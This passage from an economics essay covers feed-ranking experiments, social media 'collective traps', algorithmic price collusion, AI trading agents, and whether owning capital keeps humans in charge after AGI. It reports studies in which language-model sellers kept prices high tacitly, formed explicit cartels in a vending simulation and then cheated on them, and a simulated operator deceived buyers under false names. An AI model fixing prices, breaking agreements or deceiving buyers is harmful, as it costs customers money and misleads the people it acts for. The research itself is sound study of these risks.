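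A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Either true effect could plausibly be close to zero or above four degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes, but only in size, since nobody measured how long the shifts lasted. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Science Media Centre Spain that two degrees is a meaningful amount in this field. People also reported more anger and sadness while reading hostile posts, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

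Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

Among that quarter, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33%. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Feelings about the two parties didn't change. Among people who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off changed none of these opinions.

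This asymmetry helps explain the Meta result. People who switched to X's ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts as before. A test that only turns a ranking off can therefore miss an effect that has already happened. The two groups on X may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, because choosing the chronological feed took some effort.

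The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. Switching to chronological order affects many kinds of posts at once, and their effects may cancel out, whereas the browser extension moved only hostile posts. Their survey questions differed too, and views on a recent news story probably shift more easily than party loyalty. Ranking on X in 2023 may not have had the same effects as ranking on Facebook in 2020.

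None of the experiments tested how creators respond. The researchers changed the feeds of a few thousand people, so creators were still writing for an audience whose feeds were mostly unchanged. If a platform changed its ranking for a whole country, creators might start to post differently after some months. The reporter's drift towards picking fights is therefore plausible, but the feed experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out.

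### What students would pay for everyone to leave

All these studies compare one feed with another. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people were glad that the platforms existed at all, using answers collected in 2023 from more than 1,000 students at American colleges.

Students first named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The experimenters would later draw an offer at random, and a student would get it only if it was at least the amount they had named. A student's best strategy was therefore to name their true minimum. Asking for more would never raise the offer, and a student who would accept $40 but asked for $60 would miss out on an offer of $50.

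Next, students named a payment assuming that all the other participants at their university had also received an offer to deactivate. Finally, they said what they would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to deactivate. The experimenters told them that this joint deactivation would go ahead if two thirds of the students at their university signed up.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
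|---|---|---|
| Payment users want for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want if others have an offer too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The answers imply a large cost of being left out. Let *u*(in) be a TikTok user's well-being on the platform, *u*(out) their well-being if they alone left, and *u*(none) their well-being if nobody used it. The averages give

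*u*(in) − *u*(out) = 55 and *u*(in) − *u*(none) = −24,

so *u*(out) is 79 below *u*(none). In other words, being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse than a campus without TikTok. For Instagram the difference is $53. On average, the students are therefore in much the same position as the two firms.

A platform can grow this way even if few people like it. Suppose ten students differ in how much they mind being left out. The first joins because the app is fun, the second once one student has joined, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up on the app, though nine may wish it had never appeared. UNSW (2026), an Australian university, describes a model with the same pattern and compares it to parties that people attend only because others are going.

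*Non-User Externalities* (Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who feel left out can escape that harm by joining, whereas people downstream from a factory can't escape its pollution by polluting too. Each person who joins makes things harder for those who still stay away. The paper's survey of 25 product markets found harms to non-users in many of them, so the problem isn't limited to social media.

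Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone use. Students valued the maps even when asked about everyone losing them, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them. For Instagram, students put the chance that the collective deactivation would happen at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were more in favour of everyone leaving, which suggests that students' doubts made the estimates too cautious.

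A bigger limitation is that only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually tired of the apps. The shares also changed when users were asked the simpler question of whether they would prefer a world without the app. Only 33% of TikTok users said yes, although 60% would pay to have their campus go without TikTok for a month. For Instagram, 57% said yes, which was more than the share who would pay. The finding that many of these students feel trapped is fairly solid, but the exact share is uncertain.

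### Does use prove benefit?

People often defend popular products by pointing out that nobody has to use them. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it infers what people prefer from what they choose. About nine in ten of the student users wanted to be paid to leave TikTok if the other students stayed, so forcing a single student off it would usually make that student worse off.

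But the student is choosing between using TikTok and being the only one who doesn't, so the choice doesn't show whether the student is better off than if nobody had TikTok. The usual calculation would credit TikTok with $55 of benefit per user for the month, while the better comparison gives a loss of $24. This can happen even when users are rational and have enough willpower. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), among users who wished that everyone would leave, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

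Willpower is a separate reason for doubt. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) reports an estimate by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that digital addiction drives about a third of social media use. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes one of their experiments, in which participants could set daily time limits that they usually couldn't override immediately. 89% used the limits without being paid to, and the time they spent fell and stayed lower. A time limit helps someone who watches more than they intended to, but not a student who would happily delete the app if their friends deleted it too.

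A chronological Instagram could create the same trap if everyone's friends were on it, so the trap isn't evidence against engagement ranking in particular. The audit of Twitter and the experiments on campus therefore document different problems, and a platform could solve one without solving the other.

### What the company decides and what competition imposes

Replacing one creator changes very little because another will pick the fight instead, but replacing the people who run the platform could change a great deal. In most markets no single participant sets the prices, whereas on a platform one company writes the formula that determines how many views a post gets. The company can make provocation less profitable for every creator at once, much as a fine would have done for the two firms. It could also pay creators according to how much users benefit.

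Calling the result harm without an agent is therefore only partly right. A company that wants people to stay longer need not intend to make them angry. But platforms constantly test changes on their users, and since 2023 their managers have also been able to read outside audits. A company that knows what its ranking does and keeps it is responsible for the effects, just as a factory that has measured its pollution in a river is responsible for it, even if the factory only wants to sell its product.

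Gauthier and colleagues note that their results depend on the preferences of X's owner, which would make the political tilt a matter of choice. They also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. Because the tilt predates Musk's ownership, it may come partly from what users react to. Neither study shows how much of the tilt comes from the owner's choices and how much from users' reactions.

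How much competition constrains a company depends on what the company would lose by offering a better feed. Suppose the better feed reduces viewing time by 2%. If users stay, the company loses about 2% of its advertising income, and keeping the old feed is a choice to put that money first. If instead 2% of the remaining users move to a rival every month, 38% will have left after two years, and a new chief executive might not be able to keep the better feed.

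How much engagement a platform loses seems to depend on how it changes the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts when they moved hostile posts down. People reposted 0.46% of posts instead of 0.74%, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Abandoning engagement ranking altogether seems likely to lose more, since Twitter's own tests found that the ranking increased the time people spent there. On this evidence, the company largely decides how prominent hostile posts are, while competition may do more to keep engagement ranking itself in place. None of the experiments measured whether users would leave for a rival over months or years.

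Bursztyn and colleagues show that a trap can arise with only one platform, because the pressure comes from other users. They also found that people who used several platforms were trapped, so more competitors wouldn't necessarily free anyone. They point out that a company can raise demand by making life unpleasant for people who stay away, which makes the trap worse. Apple's messaging app, for example, shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which may sell iPhones to people who don't want to stand out.

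Companies can remove such features on their own. Instagram, for instance, tested hiding public like counts between 2019 and 2021. But some of the pressure would remain even if a platform had well-meaning managers and none of these features, because a student who quit without their friends would still miss what those friends were sharing there.

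## What pricing software and trading agents do without an agreement

A social media company can change its ranking for every creator at once, but nobody has that control over a market where each seller runs its own pricing software. Even if every program does what its owner wants, which is to earn more, customers can pay too much because the sellers cooperate. If the two firms in the earlier game had been setting prices, "careful" would have meant a high price and "fast" a low one, so customers would have benefited when both managers chose "fast".

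### How programs learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates pairs of simple programs selling rival products that cost 1 to make. Sellers who thought only about the current round would charge about 1.47, the competitive price in this market. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93.

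The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the last round, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate *Q* of all the profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updated the cell it had just used:

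new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (*π* + *δ* × highest *Q* in the next row).

Here *π* is the profit in that round, *α* is the speed of learning, and *δ* is the weight on the future, which was 0.95. If *α* is 0.15, the old estimate is 6.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest estimate in the next row is 6.20, the new estimate is 6.03. The programs picked most prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate. They had no information about demand, couldn't send each other messages and had no instructions to cooperate.

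On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on their settings. They reached 85% in the main experiment.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing a chance to profit by undercutting each other. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the typical sequence was as follows:

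1. The first program cuts its price, while the second still charges 1.78.
2. In the next round, the second program cuts its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, however large or small the first cut was. The first program, now free to choose again, charges slightly more than that. If its forced cut was small, it has to go even lower than before.
3. Both programs then raise their prices step by step. In most cases they are back at the old level after five to seven rounds.

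The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4%, and fewer than one cut in twenty paid off. The high prices depended on retaliation. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could react to a cut, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

The researchers also ran a close version of the replacement test by giving trained programs new partners. The profit measure dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had its own way of coordinating. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Replacing one seller thus disrupts the high prices temporarily, but a new seller that also learns to maximise profit helps restore them.

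With medium settings, learning took about 850,000 rounds, or eight years if a round lasts five minutes, although profits began to rise much earlier. Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The measure was 64% with three programs and 56% with four, whereas early laboratory studies almost never found people colluding silently in groups of four.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, so rivals can see it almost at once. Pricing software that learns from such data became widely available there in 2017. Stations don't announce that they use it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from how each station set its prices.

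Clark and Ershov (2023), who worked on the study, explain its method in a shorter article. The researchers tracked how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals' prices, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they looked for the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in summer 2017.

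A station with an ambitious manager might buy software and also earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether headquarters was encouraging it, since headquarters' policy should not depend on the manager of one station. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

The study found that margins rose mainly at stations with competitors nearby. If the software had raised margins innocently, for example by forecasting demand better, stations without nearby competitors should have gained as well. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them had adopted the software, compared with areas where none had. Margins did not rise where only some had adopted it, according to the passage from the study that Harrington (2024) quotes.

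An invented example shows why every station might need the software for prices to stay up. Two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre and earn €500. If one cuts its margin to 9 cents and takes 2,000 litres a day from the other, it earns €630 a day until its rival responds. If the rival matches the cut within minutes, both soon earn €450 a day, less than before the cut. If only one station can react that fast, it can still profit by undercutting the slower one, so prices stay up only when both react quickly.

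The German data are consistent with this explanation. After all the stations in an area had adopted pricing software, each was more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In a draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station area had adopted the software. One would expect such a delay if the programs had to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

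The researchers never saw the software, however, and couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Harrington reports that programs from one developer, a2i Systems, were widely used in Germany. If neighbours bought the same program, its designers may have contributed more to the result than independent learning did. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

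### Sellers that run on language models

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the first test, by Fish and colleagues, of whether such sellers would reach high prices without being asked to collude. The sellers reached high prices within a few dozen rounds, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

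*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) repeated the experiment with four sellers and newer models. Each seller was told to maximise long-run profit, was given a record of the last 20 rounds, and could not communicate with the others. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 of 200 rounds for markets in which all four sellers used the same model.

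| Model | Average price | Profit (0% = competitive, 100% = monopoly) | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

In most runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. This, rather than competition, caused their low profit, so the high prices hurt the owners as well as the customers. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their written notes, the sellers described this as a stable form of cooperation.

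Retaliation was also much rarer than among Calvano's programs. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers lowered their prices only about a fifth of the time when a rival newly undercut them. A more aggressive rival could probably have taken many of their customers. Calvano and colleagues reserve "collusion" for high prices supported by a scheme of reward and punishment. Some of Lee's markets may not count as collusive by that standard, though customers pay the same high prices either way.

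Lee used each provider's cheapest model at the lowest reasoning setting. More capable models have gone further when they could talk. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email one another under pseudonyms. They were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

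These cartels were explicit agreements, which makes them a different problem from collusion without an agreement. Sol's behaviour also shows an old weakness of cartels, which is that every member gains by cheating if it can avoid punishment.

### Would it happen in a real market?

Lee cites studies in which prices looked collusive only because the programs had experimented too little to find better ones. Calvano and colleagues' forced price cuts are good evidence against this explanation for their own programs, but other learning methods behave differently. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price.

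Language models could keep prices high even in this harsh market, but whether they did depended on how the experimenters set them up. Models that chose a price every round, with a full record of their rival's prices, often kept prices high. Models that updated their pricing only occasionally, with a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A company that buys such a system may choose between these set-ups to save money, without knowing that the choice affects competition.

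*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) raises another objection, that most experiments use nearly identical sellers. It shows in a model that differences in patience undermine high prices, because a seller who cares little about later rounds has more to gain from undercutting now. Differences between language models seem to have less predictable effects. In Lee's experiment, markets with two Claude and two Gemini sellers reached 92% on the profit scale, more than markets with only Claude or only Gemini sellers, while markets with one seller of each of the four models reached only 2%. Overall, the difference between mixed and uniform markets was too small to rule out chance.

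The evidence from petrol stations remains the best reply to the critics, because real customers paid those margins. But petrol is unusually well suited to tacit collusion, because a few local sellers offer nearly the same product and can see each other's prices immediately. The evidence supports concern about similar markets much more than a general claim that pricing software raises all prices.

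### When sellers cut prices until they fail

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) reports the opposite failure. Five sellers, all run by the same language model, sold one product for 365 simulated days. Each seller paid 1 per unit of stock and 2 a day in overheads. Each customer compared a few sellers and bought from the cheapest. The table shows the results when customers compared three sellers.

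| Model | Sellers that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.9 |

The Gemini and GPT sellers undercut one another until they were losing money on every sale. Customers gained at first, but once most sellers had gone bankrupt, the survivors charged more than three times the unit cost. Letting customers compare more sellers made the collapse worse, because a seller that was slightly too expensive lost nearly all its sales.

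Karten and colleagues tried to stabilise the market by adding sellers instructed never to sell below cost or follow rivals' price cuts. When each customer saw only one seller, having three of these sellers out of five was enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or less. When customers compared three sellers, all five had to have these instructions if they ran on Gemini. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of sellers failed, however many had the instructions. Training worked better than instructions. After the researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market healthy, 68% of the untrained sellers competing with it survived, compared with none before.

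The set-up made failure easier than it would be in most real markets. Sellers paid a daily tax of 5% on their cash, which would halve an idle reserve in two weeks. In a real market, a human owner would probably step in before a shop had sold below cost for months. There were also only three runs for each combination.

The cure resembles the first problem, because a seller that holds its price and refuses to follow rivals down is doing what a cartel would want. In the stable markets, prices were between about 1.5 and 2.7 times unit cost. If the five sellers shared 30 sales a day equally, a price of about 1.33 times unit cost would cover the product and overheads, before the tax. Prices in some of the stabilised markets were therefore close to fair, while customers in others paid about twice the fair price.

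In the second *Agent Bazaar* market, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and a single operator ran up to nine of the sellers under false names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The operator advertised poor cars as good ones, and when bad reviews ruined one name, it replaced that name with a new one that had a decent rating. With three false sellers, the operator took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17%, and buyers made about 40% fewer bids. Honest sellers also lost business, much as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's model.

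When half the sellers were false, telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30%. A specially trained buyer spotted 92% of the false sellers, up from 88% before that training. Unlike the price collapse, this harm came from intent, because the researchers told the operator to deceive.

### Investors whose software sells on the same day

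In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, as automated traders reacted to each other's orders. AI agents could bring ordinary savers into this kind of chain reaction. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses 33 years of real share returns to simulate a market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients.

One might worry most that all these agents run on a few language models and so think alike. Kohli measures this by asking how many independent investors would show as much variety of opinion as the whole crowd. For a large number of clients, the answer is

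*N* = 1 / [(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)].

*H* measures how concentrated the market for models is. It is 0.66 if one company has about 80% of users, as was the case for chatbots in September 2026. Kohli puts *ρ*, the share of the models' opinions that is common to all of them, at 0.48. The share of variation that comes from clients' own circumstances, *h*, is put at 0.4. With these values, *N* is about 2.0. It would reach only 3.5 even with countless small model providers.

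In the simulation, however, this sameness did not make market-wide selling worse. Opinions mostly moved money between shares, which led to crowding in particular shares. The automatic risk rules made everyone sell at once. Suppose an agent's rule is to keep a portfolio's volatility, the size of its usual swings, at 15%. If the market's volatility doubles from 15% to 30%, the agent must sell half the shares. Thousands of agents with the same rule and the same data sell on the same day, which pushes prices down and volatility up, so they may have to sell again. Each agent is doing its job for its client, and a single client who switched the rule off would have almost no effect on the market.

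In the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents managing 5% of the market pushed it down by at least 1.4% through their trades alone. That was 1.8 times the figure for older automated advisers, which review clients once a month on different days. Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, but made the low point of the 2008 crisis slightly shallower because they had sold early and were buying again before the bottom.

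Together, varying the rules between clients, spreading sales over several days and limiting the agents' share of trading cut the worst losses by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Using more model providers made no difference to market-wide selling, but it limited the damage when one provider's model was compromised. By 2025, the Bank of England and other supervisors had warned about both herding and concentration. Kohli's results suggest they should look at the risk rules first.

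The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Kohli had to assume how many agents use each rule, and the actual 2020 returns already reflect sales by real funds with similar rules.

### Laws that look for an agreement

Competition law in most countries punishes firms for agreeing on prices, but not for high prices alone. Clark and Ershov explain that courts look for communication between firms because they can rarely be sure why prices are high and can't inspect the pricing rules in managers' heads. An email proposing a minimum price, such as Sol's, is such evidence. Calvano's programs leave no such evidence, and a station that buys pricing software on its own initiative would normally break no law.

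Cases in which competitors buy the same software are harder. The developer may pass information between them even if they never speak. More than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused the American company RealPage of helping landlords to raise rents this way. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the US Justice Department that would restrict its use of competitors' private data. But in August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licences themselves did not restrain competition between the hotels.

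Since January 2026, California has explicitly banned firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It has also made it easier for lawsuits over such conduct to get past the first stage. New York passed a law in October 2025 that bars landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates rents among them. EU law covers "concerted practices" as well as formal agreements, and European Commission guidelines from 2023 hold firms responsible for prices their algorithms set. A European firm may still watch its rivals' public prices and adapt to them on its own.

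These rules mainly cover shared software and private data. They probably would not cover two sellers whose separate programs learn from public prices, the case Calvano and colleagues simulated.

An authority can test programs, which it can't do with managers. It could repeat Calvano's experiment by feeding a program a rival's price cut and checking whether the program retaliates. Clark and Ershov suggest doing this before firms use the software. But Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers might well pass this test, since they kept prices high while seldom retaliating. It would also be hard to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers did most to raise the price but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged a few cents less and took the customers.

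## Would owning capital keep people in charge of the economy?

Pricing software and trading agents earn money for whoever owns them. If AI systems did nearly all the work, people would get most of their income this way, as profit, interest and rent instead of wages. Some economists therefore expect that people could stop working and still direct the economy as its owners. That depends largely on who the owners are and what ownership would still let them do.

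### What would happen to wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has also advised Anthropic since May 2025. In the model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the computing power used for the same job, and *α* is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human work.

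Some work is a bottleneck, meaning roughly that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue without more of it. Computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people couldn't keep up with demand. People may still do this work alongside them, and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

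Wages stay above zero because computing power always has another use. A computer that keeps a shop's accounts can't design a power station at the same time, so a person who keeps the accounts frees the computer for other work. In the long run, that person earns what the freed computing power produces. Suppose one unit of computing power produces £2,000 a year, and replacing a worker takes 10 units. The worker then earns £20,000 a year, however large the economy gets. The table shows an economy with 1,000 such workers.

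| Units of computing power | Total income | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £40 million | £20 million | 50% |
| 90,000 | £200 million | £20 million | 10% |
| 990,000 | £2 billion | £20 million | 1% |

As computing power grows without limit, labour's share of income tends to zero. Supplementary work doesn't prevent this, because firms would automate it if wages exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

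The limit may be some way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would catch up in about 16 years, or 23 by the higher figure. This is a very rough guide, because the figure for computers comes from 2023 and many jobs may need far less computing than a whole brain can do.

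Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Some of them could always produce things the old way, so a competitive market has to pay them at least what they would earn that way. The argument fails if they also need land. Suppose a tenant farmer grows crops worth £30,000 and pays £10,000 in rent, which leaves £20,000. If companies that want to build data centres bid the rent up to £25,000, farming leaves only £5,000. A farmer who owned the field would be no worse off, because the higher rent would be theirs.

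Individual workers can lose even if total wages rise. Someone whose skill is scarce earns a premium until computers can do every task that needs it, and then their pay drops to the cost of the computing power that replaces them. Restrepo expects such drops to be sudden if computing power is plentiful and firms are only waiting for better algorithms. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks.

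People might also pay extra for a human teacher or therapist, which would keep more income in human hands. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, doubts the effect would be large, because people have been replacing local tailors and musicians with catalogues and recordings for 200 years. Restrepo adds that a patient who prefers a human doctor might change their mind if a machine were much better at curing them.

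The labour share is still about 60%, roughly where it has been throughout industrialisation, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a June conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. The conversation discusses a collapse as a scenario for working out what data economists should collect, so the 60% is only a baseline for measuring AI's effect. Finding that effect would require comparing industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that didn't. Even if the national figure stayed stable, the labour share could be falling in software companies while more people worked in hospitals.

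### If people own the machines

A falling labour share doesn't have to reduce people's total income, because the money companies save on wages can go to their owners. Tom Davidson, who thinks most of the danger lies in misaligned AI and concentrated power, makes this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and superhuman AI can invest for them. Owners therefore wouldn't need to understand the new economy to profit from it, just as people with pensions don't need to understand the companies their pensions invest in.

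Davidson adds that only a small fraction of people own much capital. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, according to Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in property, mostly family homes, which would be of little use to anyone building robots.

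Inequality of this kind used to partly correct itself. When rich people bought more machines, they needed workers to run them, so wages rose and each further machine earned less. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think this is why the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim that, without redistribution or shocks such as wars, wealth had always tended to concentrate. They expect him to be right once machines can run themselves. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that their essay mixes up several questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. These questions need separate answers, but the figures on who owns shares today don't depend on them.

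Today's owners may not own the most valuable capital of the future. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years the owners of factories and railways had overtaken them. An aristocrat would have struggled to buy a share in every new industry, because many of the best firms started small and grew on their own profits. A growing share of capital is similarly hard to invest in today. Trammell and Patel report that private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

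Beren concludes that AI systems will build up their own wealth. If established owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth and never regain it, they have half their original share left after 69 rounds. But the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were people, and AI systems could do the same only if they could own things or if nobody could take back what they controlled. Otherwise the gains would go to the founders and investors behind the new firms, which would leave most people out but keep some humans in charge.

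### Property needs someone to enforce it

A share in a company is an entry in a database, and it has value because a state makes the company honour it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states might lose their reasons to do this for ordinary people, a problem they call "the intelligence curse" after the resource curse of oil-rich countries. Since the Industrial Revolution, states that educated their people and let them trade freely have usually become stronger than those that didn't, so rivalry between states has mostly benefited citizens. If AI did the work, a state that spent its money on schools could fall behind one that spent it on data centres.

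People would also depend more on what they own than they do today. A carpenter who loses their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives off shares and can't find work would have no other way to support themselves if they lost the shares.

Economists have replied that states already support many people whose work they don't need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Rich people also enforce taxes on one another, because each person's taxes help fund the courts that make the others pay. Welfare payments show that a state can support people for decades after they stop working. They are weaker evidence about a state that needs hardly anyone's work, because today's pensioners can vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to be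 pensioners themselves.

A bolder reply is to give AI systems property too. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems that relied on property rights wouldn't steal from humans or kill them, because this would undermine a system that was very valuable to the AIs, which might fear that they would be next. But people have often respected property selectively. Colonial governments, for example, protected settlers' farms while taking land from the people who already lived there. Assadi's proposal also drops the assumption that all capital income goes to humans, so it might keep people safe without keeping them in charge.

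How much control people have also depends on how they hold capital. Trammell and Ho compare a basic income, which gives people money but no say in any company, with a state investment fund that votes on citizens' behalf and with shares that citizens own directly. They also imagine a more extreme option, in which each owner could switch off some of the machines. This would give owners a power that an ordinary dividend does not, similar to workers' power to strike, but they admit that it could be very dangerous if done badly.

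### Owners who can't check what their agents do

Even an owner with secure property has to know what the machines are doing with it. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that checking AI agents' work will become the economy's scarce input. More computing power makes it cheaper for agents to do a task, but checking the result takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper. The range of tasks agents can do therefore grows faster than the range people can afford to check.

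A firm can then profit by leaving the work unchecked. Suppose an agent brings a firm £100 a day, and checking its work costs £60 but prevents all errors. Without checks, errors cost the firm £20 and other people £70. The firm earns £80 if it doesn't check and £40 if it does, so it doesn't check, even though the net gain to everyone, including the firm, is £10 without checks and £40 with them. This is an externality, like the factory's pollution, and Catalini and colleagues expect such harm to build up unseen because the agents' measured results look good. They call the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is enormous but does people little good.

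They also expect fewer people to be competent to check AI's work. Junior staff learn a profession by doing its routine work, and firms automate that work first. Senior staff write down what they know, and firms use those records to train the systems that replace them. Using AI to check AI is only a partial solution, because systems with similar training can miss the same errors.

Shareholders can easily check whether a dividend has arrived, but it is much harder to tell whether it should have been larger, or whether the company did something they would have forbidden. Beren points out that investors with small stakes in hundreds of companies have little reason to study any one of them, and that managers already know far more than they do. Owners could therefore keep receiving money long after they stopped directing anything. Catalini and colleagues think that better tools for checking, training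 for experts and liability rules could prevent the hollow outcome.

### Are economists assuming too much stability?

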